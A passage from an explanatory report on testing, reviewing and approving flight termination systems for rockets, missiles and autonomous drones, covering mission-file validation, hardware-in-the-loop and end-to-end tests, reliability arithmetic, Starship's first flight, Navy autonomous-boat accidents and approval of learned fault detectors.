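Only one of the eight runs should end the flight. A team that tested only that run would not notice if both preconditions were missing from the file, and the missile might then destroy itself in its first planned turn.

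Someone who did not write the file should work out the expected results from the range's map and written safety plan. If the team gets them by running the file, the test will pass whatever the file contains. Even a careful validation only shows that the file matches the plan, so it will not catch an error in the plan itself, such as treating a busy beach as empty.

### Hardware-in-the-loop runs

In a hardware-in-the-loop run, the real termination unit receives simulated sensor data and responds as if it were flying. The Range Commanders Council requires onboard units to accept such data in their final flight configuration. For satellite navigation, engineers can cover the antennas with "hats" that supply a simulated signal, or feed digital data directly into the unit. They can then freeze a sensor's reading, cut off the satellite signal or make two position sources give conflicting data.

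Simulator runs can reveal slow responses, numerical overflows and mistakes in how the termination unit handles missing data. A run with Ariane 5's own trajectory would have exposed the overflow that led to the loss of flight 501. But the simulator may rely on the same assumptions as the unit. If both underestimate drag, the simulated wreckage will land where the unit predicts, so the runs will not show that the prediction is wrong.

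Flying the unit on another aircraft removes some of those assumptions. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a flight on 13 September 2025 in which a crewed NASA aircraft carried a missile's termination unit. The unit, running the Space Force's Core Autonomous Safety Software, issued termination commands after the aircraft crossed stored boundaries and after a simulated loss of satellite navigation. It also disabled itself after the aircraft crossed a gate, as the file specified. The flight cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods.

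The result is encouraging because the unit worked in flight with real antennas and a real radio. However, the system's own developers ran the test, and it covered one flight on an aircraft that does not shake or accelerate like a missile. They also tested only situations for which they had configured a response.

### The end-to-end test

Shortly before the flight, the crew tests the whole chain in its final configuration, from the sensor input or radio command to the firing circuit. A simulator takes the detonator's place. The test can reveal a broken wire, swapped connectors or a stuck fuel valve.

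The test result soon goes out of date. The FAA draft allows the test no earlier than 14 days before the first planned launch date. The crew must repeat it if someone disconnects a cable or changes the configuration, or if anything else, such as a lightning strike, casts doubt on the system. A combat missile may spend ten years in a container and then launch within minutes, so it could not meet such a rule. Its owners would have to rely on built-in self-tests and periodic tests of a few stockpiled missiles, which would reveal less about the missile they fire.

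The test also ends at the detonator, so it doesn't show whether the explosion would break up the vehicle. The standard covers that with a separate break-up analysis.

### Starship's first flight

On 20 April 2023 SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Texas on its first full test flight. Fires near the engines cut the booster's connection to its main flight computer, and the rocket lost control and began to tumble. According to SpaceX, the onboard termination system issued the destruct command and all the detonators fired as expected, but the rocket broke up only after an "unexpected delay", which Elon Musk, the company's head, put at about 40 seconds.

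A vehicle moving at 250 metres a second covers ten kilometres in 40 seconds. The boundary margin in the earlier missile example allowed for a 1.2-second delay, or 300 metres. The decision logic on Starship seems to have worked, and it would have passed an end-to-end test with a detonator simulator. The mistake was in predicting what the charges would do to the tanks.

Musk said the fix was a much longer explosive cord to split the tanks open. SpaceX said it had improved the system and qualified it again. The FAA closed the investigation in September 2023 with 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system and stricter control of changes. On the second flight, that November, the onboard system ended the upper stage's flight and the stage broke up. This is good evidence for the new design, but the stage was much higher and faster than the first rocket had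 been, so the flight did not test the system under the same conditions.

### Independent review

The last step is a review by people who do not answer to the programme. Under the Range Commanders Council's standard, range safety staff attend the design reviews and tests, and they alone decide whether a solution meets a requirement. If a missile moves to a second range that took no part in the original approval, the second range's staff can restore a requirement that the first range waived.

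Old approvals can last a long time, though. The standard exempts approved systems from later editions unless the programme obtains new equipment, the vehicle changes substantially, someone discovers a serious hazard or an accident investigation calls for compliance. A reviewer therefore needs to know which edition a system was approved under.

Reviewers also need to see test failures. Under the FAA draft, a team whose test fails must report the failure within a day and, unless people are in danger, leave the equipment as it is until the team has contacted the regulator. Otherwise, a technician could push a loose connector back in, repeat the test and get a pass, destroying the only evidence of the fault.

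An outside reviewer can still share the designers' assumptions. Ariane 5's inertial units matched a specification that omitted the new trajectory, so a reviewer who checked the units against that specification would have found nothing wrong.

### What 0.999 means

The 2025 edition of RCC 319 keeps the target of earlier editions, a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. This means the evidence should make it unlikely that the system's failure rate is above 1 in 1,000.

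Proving this by trials alone would take a very long time. If the true reliability is R, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To rule out a reliability below 0.999 with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that 0.999ⁿ is no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

That means 2,995 trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the number to about 4,740.

| Reliability shown with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
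|---|---|
| 0.37 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |

At one destructive flight a week, 2,995 trials would take more than 57 years. One unit could complete that many ten-minute hardware-in-the-loop simulations in about three weeks. But repeated runs on one unit cannot reveal a bad solder joint in another, and they cover only the kinds of flight that testers thought to simulate.

The Range Commanders Council therefore treats the target as met if the programme follows the standard's design rules, tests the components and tests the whole system before flight. An older American rule for space launches, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), also relied on analysis, which had to account for storage, transport and handling.

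Redundancy makes the 0.999 reliability target more plausible. If two independent copies can each end the flight, the system fails only when both copies fail, so each needs a reliability of only about 0.968, because 0.032 × 0.032 is about 0.001. Demonstrating that reliability for one unit design takes 94 trials without a failure. But if one failure in twenty disables both copies, the system fails about 2.5 times in 1,000, and trials of single units would not reveal this. The 0.999 figure is therefore a prediction that depends on the design analysis, not a measured reliability.

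### Reliable hardware with the wrong rule

Hardware reliability measures the chance that the equipment works as designed, but not whether the designers chose the right rule. Suppose the hardware works 999 times in 1,000, but one mission file in 50 contains an error that would prevent a necessary termination. The system would then fail about 2.1% of the time. Reducing hardware failures to one in 10,000 would only lower this to 2.0%, while reducing file errors to one in 500 would lower it to 0.3%.

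The reliability figure can also leave out false terminations. The FAA draft counts terminating a healthy vehicle as a reliability failure, but it does not cover the software in onboard termination units or the tracking equipment that supplies their data, which are the parts most likely to cause a false termination. A programme with an onboard unit would need separate evidence for both.

### Two accidents off California

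The US Navy had two accidents in 2025 while testing autonomous boats off California. On 23 June, a support boat was towing one built by BlackSea Technologies when the BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) records that the BlackSea boat had reportedly received an "inadvertent command". Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain from the water, and the captain declined medical attention. The following month, the Navy tested a BlackSea boat alongside one built by its rival Saronic. One boat stalled, and the other ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault.

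Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. Its source was one unnamed person with direct knowledge. The Navy and both builders declined to comment.

The public accounts do not establish whether the towed boat in June or the moving boat in July had an emergency stop, or whether anyone tried to use one. In *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), The Maritime Executive reports that the moving boat rode over the other's foredeck and appeared to continue on its course. The clip is too brief to show whether it stopped later.

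Testing each program separately could easily miss a breakdown in communication between them. A better test would delay, drop and repeat the messages they exchange, and check that the stop function still works. For towing, a switch that physically disconnects the engine would be safer than any software check, and the crew could test it by sending a start command with the switch open. The July collision shows that a motionless boat can be a hazard, so a test of the stop function should involve more than one boat.

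### Crewed vehicles and lower-risk launches

Termination software that passes a fault test for an uncrewed vehicle could fail the same test for a crewed one. If engineers disable the last working processor in a termination unit on an uncrewed vehicle, the range standard requires the unit to end the flight. NASA's 2024 paper on crewed launchers objects to applying that approach to crewed vehicles, which must survive any single fault.

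Crews also need time to escape, so the Range Commanders Council has the range set a delay between engine shutdown and destruction. It puts this delay in the ground equipment. An onboard unit that works without that equipment would have to contain the delay itself, so reviewers would have one more rule to validate.

The owner of a combat weapon may share NASA's dislike of false terminations, even though the weapon has no crew, while a neutral neighbour would prefer the range's approach. The two sides need to agree on the expected result before the test, because afterwards each could call the same result a success or a failure.

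The FAA draft accepts a termination system with a reliability of 0.9 at 95% confidence for commercial launches whose foreseeable failures would each cause between 0.001 and 0.01 expected casualties. At the upper limit, a system that fails one time in ten leaves 0.001 expected casualties, ignoring any harm from termination itself, and the launch rules require no termination system below that level. The reasoning is sound, but it would not extend to the armed drone in the earlier example, which would cause 0.1 expected casualties if it crashed on farmland with its warhead live.

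### Approving a learned component

A range officer can check a fixed rule by reading it, but approval of a learned detector has to rest much more on test data. The data should cover jammed and false navigation signals, bad weather, different payloads and damage. Healthy flights under jamming matter as much as faulty ones, because a detector that has not been exposed to jamming may treat it as a fault. The tests should use whole flights that the developers have neither seen nor used for training.

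The reliability calculation also applies to false terminations. To show with 95% confidence that the detector wrongly ends fewer than one healthy flight in 1,000, the programme needs 2,995 representative healthy flights without a false termination, or about 500 hours if each lasts ten minutes. Engineers can save flying time by replaying the same recordings through each new version. But once the detector acts during a replay, for example by turning the drone, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened.

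Approval should apply to one frozen version of the detector, including its fitted values, its threshold and the code that prepares the sensor readings. Engineers can record a cryptographic hash of the approved files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them, and compare it with the hash of the files on the drone before flight. The detector must not keep learning in service, or two drones from the same batch could soon have different, unapproved detectors.

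Retraining creates a new version, which needs fresh approval. Directive 3000.09 also calls for new testing after changes to an autonomous weapon. The reviewer needs to see the results fault by fault, because a better overall score can hide new failures. Suppose the old detector catches 95 of 100 test faults and the new one catches 96. The new one may catch all five faults that the old one missed but miss four that the old one caught, and those four could all be engine failures near the ground.

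Repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe version will pass by chance. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and the developers submit 20 of them, with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The range can reduce this risk by keeping its test flights secret and replacing some of them after each attempt.

An enemy may change its jamming every few weeks, and a retrained detector takes time to approve. This is a practical reason to let a learned detector disarm the drone or tighten a boundary but leave termination to a fixed rule. The range can then review a retrained detector more quickly, because its approval of the fixed rule still stands, but it must check that the new version cannot block or delay that rule.

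### A checklist for the reviewer

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Who decided the correct result of each test? | A list dated before the runs, by someone who did not write the mission file |
| Do the tests cover every boundary edge and precondition? | Runs on both sides of each edge and limit, with each precondition on and off |
| Is the approved file the one on the vehicle? | A signature check and a copy read back from the unit after final loading |
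| How does the unit respond to missing, late or false data? | Hardware-in-the-loop recordings that include jamming, false positions and processor faults |
| What has changed since the end-to-end test? | A log of every part, cable and software change |
| How soon after the command does the vehicle stop being able to reach people? | Break-up or descent times at several heights and speeds, with the evidence behind them |
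| What could disable every copy at once? | An analysis of shared power, software, data and specifications |
| How often does the logic end healthy flights? | The number of false terminations and the hours flown, including rough weather |
| Which requirements did the range waive? | The current waivers, their expiry dates and the edition of the standard |
| Has anyone retrained a learned component? | The version's fingerprint, its training flights and a fault-by-fault comparison with the last approved version |
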